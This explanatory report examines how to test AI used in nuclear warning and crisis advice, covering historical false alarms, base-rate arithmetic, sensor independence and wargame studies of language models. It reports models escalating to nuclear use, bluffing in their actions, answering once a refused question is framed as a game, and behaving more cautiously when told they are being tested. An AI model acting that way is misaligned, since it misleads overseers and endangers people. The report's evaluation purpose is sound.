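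| Poor software, reviewers who reject only the most obvious errors | 100 | 10 | 90 |

A 99 per cent approval rate shows that the reviewers rarely change the outcome. Whether they should depends on how often the software is wrong, which the approval rate doesn't measure. The rate also leaves out errors that analysts removed before the files reached the reviewers. A low approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either, because someone who decides by tossing a coin will still approve about half of the bad files.

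The share of planted errors caught is more informative, if inspectors compare it with the share of good recommendations rejected. Catching 80 per cent of planted errors shows that a reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad if the reviewer rejects only 5 per cent of the good ones, but not if the reviewer rejects 80 per cent of those too. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a team catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. Inspectors should also count separately the cases in which a reviewer accepts the identification but refuses the strike as unwise, because otherwise restraint will be counted as error.

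Although a very short review time proves that no check happened, a long one may only mean that the officer left the file open while doing something else. The log of review times should therefore also record which planted errors each officer caught, and when. If reviewers catch 85 per cent at the start of a shift and 40 per cent at the end, the command can use this decline to decide how long a shift should be.

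## Testing AI that warns of a nuclear attack

A command can plant errors among target files and find out within days how many its reviewers catch. A program that warns of nuclear attack is much harder to test, because nobody has ever launched the kind of attack it is supposed to detect. But there is a long record of false alarms, and the documents on four of them show where the errors came from and how people recognised them.

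### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, days after it began operating, the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising Moon and set off the highest alarm then in use at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had predicted no points of impact, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, did the same, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. Neither history gives how long it took to dismiss the alarm. The 20 minutes Ray mentions is the time the Moon took to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one.

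On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) recounts that NORAD had been testing software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation had somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. But the satellites and radars had detected no launches, and NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false.

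Washington took longer to find out. In Robert Gates's account, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received one call reporting 250 missiles and another reporting 2,200. A third call cancelled the alarm one minute before he meant to telephone the president. Kimball (2019) dates the episode to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 resembles that month's fault, but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests 1979.

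On 3 June 1980 SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the error to a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent out attack messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines and telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The command posts were also receiving different numbers, in no sensible order. Within minutes they had all concluded the data were false.

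Closing down the alert took much longer. It lasted about half an hour, according to the times in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), which is as long as a missile takes to arrive from Russia. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already ruled out a threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. This produced another false warning of an attack, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

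On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, thought an American first strike would involve more than five missiles. According to RFE/RL, he also distrusted the newly installed system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he telephoned his superiors after two minutes to report a false alarm.

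### The usual lesson of the Petrov case

Petrov reported the warning of a nuclear attack to his superiors and told them it was false. In the popular version, he disobeyed orders and saved the world. According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, of a recent article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, Petrov did nothing with the warning, and his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed it on.

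According to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), Petrov's superiors at the main warning centre would have compared the satellite data with other sensors before informing the country's leaders. Vasily Lata, a retired Russian general, told PIR Center that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system for deciding on a launch. PIR Center is openly hostile to Petrov's fame, and Lata was writing 37 years later, so their account needs some caution. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Soviet forces, as far as is known, planned to fire only after nuclear explosions on their own territory.

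Petrov still deserves credit for contradicting a computer under great pressure, without knowing what his superiors would do. But some of his reasons were weaker than others. An officer who dismisses an alarm because it shows only five missiles would also dismiss a real five-missile attack, such as an unauthorised launch.

Four good outcomes are weak evidence that people are reliable. If officers believed half of all convincing false alarms, they would still reject four in a row one time in 16. The larger record is only slightly more reassuring. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, and none led to the final conference, which includes the president. By the usual statistical standard, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 per cent. These conferences took place about every four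 days, so a 2 per cent rate would mean a failure about every six months. The record is also selective, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, few people would have survived to study it.

The circumstances also helped. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that American officers might have reacted more dangerously in 1979 and 1980 if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or the two countries had been in a crisis. In all four cases, people also had some evidence that the fault had not affected, such as radars that detected nothing or missing points of impact. These cases therefore support giving officers independent evidence more than they support trusting officers' instincts.

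### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over 10 million days, or about 27,000 years, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real, even though the system would be right on 99.99 per cent of days.

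If engineers cut the false alarms tenfold, 100 would remain, and only about half of all alarms would be real. Detecting more attacks would hardly help, because the system already misses only one in 100. Days without an attack are so common that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms.

Adding a second sensor changes the result far more. Suppose it is as good as the first, and the command treats a warning as confirmed only if both report an attack. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. The table shows how quickly this gain disappears when some false alarms have a common cause, assuming the two sensors' misses are always unrelated.

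| System | Attacks detected in 10 million days | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor, a tenth of the false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors, unrelated errors | 98 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors, 10% shared | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Two sensors, all shared | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

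Requiring both sensors to agree raises the number of attacks the command misses from one in 100 to two. That matters less to a state that can retaliate after being hit than to one that relies on launch on warning.

The invented false-alarm rate is also low. Hart and Goldwater list four alarms in 18 months that were serious enough to bring in senior officers. At that rate, and with the same chance of attack, only about one alarm in 740 would be real.

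The chance of an attack can only be guessed, and it rises in a crisis. If it were 1 in 1,000 on a given day, 91 per cent of the single sensor's alarms would be real instead of 9 per cent. Officers therefore have good reason to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But jamming, military exercises and unusual launches may also make false alarms more frequent then. Testing the machine cannot show how likely the enemy is to attack that day.

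### Keeping the sensors independent

Satellites and radar can check each other because clouds that reflect sunlight may mislead a satellite but don't create a radar track. That independence is lost where their data are combined. In 1979, a false attack appeared at four command posts at once because all four screens were showing the output of the same computers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* observes that its appearance at all four posts made a local fault seem unlikely.

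If an AI program that merges satellite and radar data misreads an unfamiliar object, officers may see a confident assessment "based on two sensors" even though the error came from the program itself. Using two separate programs is safer unless their developers trained both on the same simulated attacks, in which case both may misread the same objects.

The best protection is to keep a route from each sensor to the command posts that doesn't pass through the AI. SAC could check NORAD's warning in June 1980 because the satellites and the radar watching for submarine missiles also sent their data directly to SAC. After the incident, SAC told its duty officers that in most circumstances they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct data before alerting the bombers. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the command that judges whether an attack is under way to remain separate from the one that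 would respond.

Even fully independent sensors can confirm only that a missile is flying. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for troop training, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. Even if both kinds of sensor had correctly detected the launch, officers would still have had to work out its purpose.

### What AI could improve

AI could help most with sorting objects. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. This might have helped on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the American west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took a call about it at four in the morning. He wondered how to use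 the "four or five minutes" that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

Software could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, spot a failing sensor from odd readings, and find connections between sources that an analyst would miss. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to find such connections. Some past failures needed only simpler fixes. After June 1980, NORAD added ordinary error checks, stopped using blank attack messages to test its lines, and installed a screen that showed its own staff what it was sending to others.

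A faster assessment may not give a leader more time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues point out that even a very accurate system can make a rare mistake, so officers have to verify each alarm, and verification may take as much time as the AI saved.

### What testing cannot settle

Developers can measure to some extent how well a system detects launches, because states test their missiles. In 1966 and 1967 an American system that bounced radio signals off the upper atmosphere detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches, or 94 per cent. To support a claim of 99 per cent, a system would have to detect about 300 launches in a row, which is feasible over some years. But a test usually involves one missile or a few, often from a familiar site, while an attack might involve hundreds, along with decoys, jamming and strikes on the sensors. Developers have to simulate these conditions, and a program can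 learn to recognise features of the simulation that a real attack would not have.

False alarms are harder to measure because they should be rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system gives them on fewer than one day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. They can shorten the wait by running the software on recorded data from past decades. But the recordings come from older sensors and cover only the conditions of those years, and good results on them prove little if the developers also trained the software on them.

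Average test results are less relevant when an enemy is trying to deceive the system. Wainstein and colleagues noted that someone could "deliberately" spoof the early radars, though they thought an attempt might itself serve as a warning. Small changes to the input of a machine-learning system can also cause errors that a person would never make. An enemy could look for such changes to hide an attack, or to cause so many false alarms that crews stopped believing them. Testers would learn little about the system's resistance to either tactic from a false-alarm rate measured in peacetime.

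Some conditions will be missing from the training data because nobody thought of them. In 1957, the Air Force required the Thule radar to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but Wright (2015) notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that no one had considered the Moon. Engineers solved that problem, but then satellite debris and vehicles near the antennas set off new alarms. In 1985, Congress's auditors at GAO testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had continued after the repairs that followed the faulty chip.

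### The evidence to demand

Anyone deciding whether to accept an AI warning system should insist on seeing the numbers behind its accuracy figure. Going 200 days without a false alarm proves little, since a system that averages one about every 70 days would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. The results should also be reported separately for each sensor, season and type of missile, because a good average can hide a satellite that fails whenever the sun is low.

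The software should run for at least a year alongside the existing warning system, on live data but with no connection to the forces that would respond. Developers should not change it during the trial. NORAD learned the value of separate testing from its 1979 alarm. It had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

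Testers should also try to break the system by feeding it corrupted messages, replayed exercises and data from a blinded satellite. A team that did not build it should try to deceive it. If the design relies on two sources, testers need to count how often both are wrong at the same time, because the table shows that this number matters more than either source's own error rate. Retraining the software can change its errors, so developers should repeat these tests after every update.

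Crews need to be tested together with the AI warning system. Their exercises should include convincing false alarms and simulated attacks that begin with stray data, because Hart and Goldwater doubted that crews busy tracing an error could have dealt with a real attack.

### Showing the uncertainty

In the popular version of the 1960 alarm, which Wright repeats, the system reported a Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Neither official history mentions that figure. A similar number on a modern screen would be dangerous because an officer could easily mistake a program's confidence that an object is a missile for the probability that the country is under attack.

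A better display would list what each sensor has detected and when the next one could confirm it. A lack of radar detections is evidence against an attack only once the missiles should have risen above the radar's horizon. Before then, the screen should read "cannot see yet" instead of "no detection". It should also show how many similar alarms there have been and how many were false. The display should warn officers when the data look unlike anything in the software's training, though this warning will sometimes fail because the software can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when the data are unfamiliar.

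The officers who assess the warning can study the range of probabilities for a leader who has only a few minutes. They can then pass on a short statement, such as "one of two sensors reports five missiles, and radar can confirm in six minutes". If the display gives a probability of attack, it should also show the assumed chance of an attack that day, and how the probability changes if that assumption is ten times too high or too low.

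## Testing language models that advise in a crisis

A statement such as "radar can confirm in six minutes" describes the sensor evidence but doesn't recommend a response. A large language model can draft such a statement, but it can also predict an opponent's reaction, compare the options and recommend one, and it will usually sound confident whether the recommendation is good or bad. Researchers have tested these models by having them play national leaders in wargames and by asking them what a state should do in a crisis. The answers depend so heavily on the set-up that a buyer can learn more from seeing what changed them than from any single percentage.

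### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models lead two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed its opponent and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced its intended action, which Payne calls a signal, and separately chose an action from a ladder of 30, running from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The action could differ from the signal, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time and saw the other's signal and action only afterwards. Claude's actions matched its signals 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per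 cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. In 70 per cent of the cases where Claude's action fell between a nuclear demonstration and a limited nuclear strike, the action went further than its signal.

Payne also added accidents. When a model chose any nuclear move, even a signal, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the model whose move was replaced learned that this was a mistake. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A game against its own copy counts as two appearances.

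| Reached at least this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Nuclear threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threatened cities in 76 per cent. The first figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because threats against cities rank above tactical strikes on the escalation ladder and so seem to count towards it.

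Full nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose one by the fourth turn of a scenario about first strikes. GPT-5.2 never chose one, but the accident rule turned its final warning in one game and its series of tactical strikes in another into full attacks. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's charts count these accidents as the model's behaviour. Payne's text explains the accidents, but anyone who read only the totals would think GPT-5.2 was the most willing to launch a full attack.

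No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took, in about 7 per cent of choices, was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. The scoring rules probably contributed to this. Each turn, territory went to the side that had chosen the higher rung, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory and got nothing in return. In a real crisis, a concession can win something in return, as in 1962, when Washington secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey and Moscow withdrew its own from Cuba.

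GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost every game against the other two models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its games. But the stories in the games with deadlines were also more alarming. In one, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and another included a plot to overthrow the government and advice that "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The best evidence that the deadline itself mattered comes from a contest over mining rights, where nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still reached tactical use or beyond, though it played only two such games.

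Payne answers the charge that Cold War briefings primed the models to escalate by arguing that models need a recognisable setting, that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently with identical briefings. In a scenario about leading an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities in a 16-turn game. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show how far the shared briefings and scoring pushed all three models to escalate.

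### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

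In the escalation scenarios, the model had to choose between no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

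That looks far milder than Payne's 95 per cent, but part of the gap arises because Payne's figure is a share of games and this one is a share of answers. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it at least once. A low rate per answer may therefore still add up to a substantial risk if a staff consults the model throughout a crisis.

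All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. At least four runs agreed on 67 per cent, so the answers were not close to random. But on 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was typical. Consistency also does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini, the most consistent model, recommended nuclear use most often.

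Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent when it advised Pakistan and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Still, an exercise in which a model plays North Korea will contain many more nuclear threats than one in which it plays the United States, whether or not that is realistic.

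Framing had a smaller effect. Adding sentences that described the state's survival as being in danger and a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

A fixed list of answers can force a model to recommend something it would not otherwise propose. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, where they proposed conditional cooperation. The researchers defend fixed lists because such lists let them change one thing at a time, and they could match most of the models' alternatives to a listed option. This defence is reasonable for comparing models, but a working adviser would mostly write conditional proposals,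 which the main benchmark doesn't measure.

### A different language, a different recommendation

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game about two countries, Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so launching them always wins and Beta can't retaliate. The first nine rounds are the same in every run, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

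When Alpha was winning anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When neither side was ahead, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate when Alpha was winning fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

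The language of the reasoning had more effect than the language of the question. With the question in English and Alpha winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs when given no instruction about which language to reason in, in 93 per cent when told to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launches even though it contained no information about the crisis. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not check this against the training data.

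These launch rates are weak evidence of what the models would advise in a real crisis. The scenario is a game in which the model's leaders expect it to win, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians. The comparison between languages is still valid because the situation was otherwise identical. Touchent chose a game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. If a model refuses a direct question but answers it once someone calls it a game, a buyer can't treat the refusal as a safeguard.

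### Earlier wargames and the comparison with people

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues started much of this work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had five models each run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust it to give more answers like the highly rated ones.

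Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of that game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its output lowered the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to write down ways to de-escalate before each move lowered the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear moves. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their result is good evidence that the escalation can be changed, but they tested only one model from one peaceful starting point. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a nation that gave up everything would have scored well. The instruction that more than halved the escalation score was under 50 words long, and a careless user's instruction of similar length might double it.

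Few of these studies include human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts in 48 teams (an earlier abstract gives 107). The experts and the models played the same crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine, so the newer models resembled people less. Each model also wrote out a discussion among the members of an imaginary team, who hardly ever argued, so a commander who wants to hear disagreement would hear little from such a simulation. Describing all the imaginary members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

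### What causes the escalation

Critics doubt that these games reveal much about a real crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract contests between models give limited insight, and recommends concrete scenarios that draw on exercises with people. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that no AI has the role these studies give it. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but points out that armed forces already use AI for analysis and decision support. This objection therefore applies more to alarming headlines than to the research.

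The cause of the escalation is still unknown. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, said it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", and that her team didn't really know why. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the training text, which contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about how crises end peacefully.

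In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from the games AI players are put in. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, they avoided war but set off nuclear weapons as demonstrations. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, they avoided even the demonstrations. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

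Each version had only a few runs, as League and Dawson stress. If the result holds, a model doesn't need a list of violent options to choose nuclear use, and its instructions matter a great deal. Training may matter too, because Payne's models behaved differently with the same instructions. League and Dawson propose a follow-up test of a few hundred runs, with one fixed model and one scenario, that would vary whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a list. The answer matters to buyers. If the model is the main cause, another model may be safer, but if the goal is, an officer who types "we must win" could make even a carefully chosen model dangerous.

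All of these results also go out of date quickly. By September 2026, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) covered newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average answer was 20.7, but adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced it to 7.3 and lowered every model's score. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models with it. A buyer who tells a model it is being tested may therefore measure behaviour that officers will not see when they use it.

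### A test plan for a buyer

The buyer should test the product that officers will use, with its instructions, documents and tools, since these may make it behave differently from the bare models in the benchmark. As with warning software, the version must stay fixed during the tests, which the buyer should repeat after every update. The scenarios should be new, because a developer could train a model on the ones Jensen and colleagues have published. Each test in the table changes one thing and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

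| Test | What the buyer changes | Result that counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Nothing | Some runs recommend restraint and others a nuclear threat |
| Option order | The order of the list | The recommendation depends on an option's position |
| Language | The language of the file, and separately of the reasoning | One language produces more violent advice |
| Country | The names of the states | The advice changes in ways that specialists can't explain by doctrine or forces |
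| Pressure | A deadline, or an instruction to win | The model jumps to a level of force that human teams avoid |
| Option to decline | "None of these" and "more information needed" | The model recommends an attack although the file lacks a vital fact |
| Sign of a test | A sentence announcing the test | The model is restrained only when the sentence is there |
| Human teams | People answer the same file in the same time | The model recommends force that every team rejects, or never offers a concession that many teams choose |

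Five runs are too few to find rare bad advice. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of ten, five runs will miss it 59 per cent of the time, and 30 runs will miss it 4 per cent of the time. Advice that appears once in 100 runs takes about 300 runs to find with 95 per cent confidence. If the buyer has 20 scenarios, three languages and four countries, and tries each combination with and without a deadline and with and without the sentence announcing a test, there are 960 prompts. At 30 runs each, they produce 28,800 answers, less than a tenth of what the benchmark collected.

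Repeating a test can't reveal a bias that affects every run, as League and Dawson point out. The buyer therefore needs to compare the model with something else, and teams of officers and diplomats are probably the best choice. Because teams are expensive, they might work through only five of the scenarios. Jensen and colleagues did without a human comparison because teams will disagree with one another, so the buyer needs enough teams to see the range of their answers. Some teams should work with the model's advice and some without it, to measure automation bias.

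Some results should rule out a use of the model regardless of its average score. If the same file produces a nuclear threat in one run and no escalation in the next, the advice depends on chance, so the model should not recommend options. The same applies if changing the language or the order of the options reverses the recommendation more often than repeating the same question does. If the model shows restraint only when told it is being tested, the buyer should disregard its good results. A model that never proposes a concession should not draft the list of options, because a leader who chooses from the list won't see what is missing. A model that advises restraint whatever the facts is also useless as an adviser. A model that fails in these ways might still be suitable for translating or finding documents if it passes separate tests for that work.

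Passing every test would not qualify a model to give nuclear advice. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), by Scale AI, which built the benchmark with CSIS, warns that following its recommended practices would not by itself show that a model is ready to inform national-security decisions. Nuclear advice also has no record of right answers to test against, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Agreement with human teams would show only that the model advises much as they do, and they have never faced the decision themselves. Even many good answers would be evidence only about crises that resemble the ones in the test.

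## Weighing the case for keeping AI out of nuclear roles

AI's inexperience alone can't justify keeping it out of nuclear roles, because people have no more practice at responding to a nuclear attack than language models do. The debate centres on five arguments, some of which are strong against letting AI launch weapons but give little reason to stop it from summarising intelligence.

### A mistake that nobody could correct

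Engineers make complicated machines reliable partly by finding out how they fail. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a study of automated nuclear threats, gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control software caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators then grounded the fleet until Boeing changed the software. But nobody can recall or undo a mistaken nuclear launch, and there might be few people left to correct the fault. States should therefore not give AI any task in which a single uncorrected error could start a nuclear war.

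People also make terrible mistakes under stress, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. A leader woken at three in the morning might do worse than software, which doesn't get tired or frightened.

According to RTVI's summary, Nathan Orlando replies in *Salvific User Error* (in the journal *Survival*, April–May 2026) that doubt, fear and caution look like human defects but help keep deterrence stable, while AI has no moral limits and copes badly with new situations. His historical cases are weaker than he suggests, because the officers who dismissed the alarms of 1960 and 1983 had some evidence that the alarms were false. Fear can also push a leader to strike first.

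Comparing how errors spread makes a more persuasive case. An officer who panics makes a mistake at one post, where a colleague may notice it. A software fault is present at every post that runs the software and might lead to an automatic launch before anyone notices. This argument holds even if people are no more accurate than machines, as long as their mistakes leave more chances for correction.

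### Forces that can wait

If a state's nuclear weapons can survive an attack, its leader doesn't have to retaliate within minutes. An attacker who expects retaliation next week has nearly as much reason to hold back as one who expects it in ten minutes. A machine that can launch in seconds would give such a state very little extra deterrence and add a risk of error. Horowitz argues that the more a state trusts its second-strike force, the less reason it has to take risks with nuclear AI.

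That trust may not last. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that autonomous systems able to attack nuclear forces could threaten the weapons a state relies on for retaliation. Suppose a state has four submarines at sea and an opponent has a 50 per cent chance of tracking each one, independently of the others. The opponent would be tracking all four only 6 per cent of the time. If AI and better sensors raised the chance for each submarine to 90 per cent, it would be tracking all four 66 per cent of the time. Britain usually has only one submarine on patrol, so the same opponent would be tracking Britain's entire force at sea 90 per cent of the time.

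The state could respond by making its forces harder to destroy. With eight submarines at sea instead of four, the 66 per cent would fall to 43. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) that a state without missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning, though he doesn't take a position on whether to scrap them. But submarines are very expensive, and supporters of silos value them because an attacker has to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them.

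The ability to wait is a strong reason for restraint in Washington and Moscow, but a weaker one in states with small or exposed arsenals, which have the most reason to automate. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers under standing orders would launch the strike.

### Perimeter and the American proposals

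Weapons may survive an attack that kills everyone authorized to use them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this case, Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

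The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in the bunker, who were to launch small command rockets that would fly across the country and trigger the launch of all the remaining missiles. In both accounts, Perimeter needed people both to switch it on and to carry out the final step. But the officers in the bunker would have known very little beyond that there had been an explosion and that Moscow was silent. It is uncertain whether Russia still uses the system. Schwartz and Horowitz write that it may be active in some form, and the Bulletin mentions reports that it is.

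Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it can't have done much to deter an attacker. It could still have given Soviet leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, if they believed that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. This is the best argument for such a system, but it holds only if the system waits for an actual explosion.

In *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, went further and proposed an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that "detects, decides, and directs" the nuclear forces. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, also quotes the latter phrase. Lowther and McGiffin argued that new weapons had left leaders so little time that the existing NC3 might not act quickly enough. Schwartz and Horowitz list hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater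 drones among the threats behind this argument.

A supporter could argue that the president would still be in control, having chosen the responses beforehand, just as a ship's captain controls an automatic gun. But the captain has to foresee only a few kinds of object, at short range and for a short time. The president would have to foresee who might attack, with how many missiles, and whether the launch might be an accident or the work of a rogue commander. A system acting on earlier instructions also couldn't take account of a phone call from Moscow explaining that the launch was a mistake.

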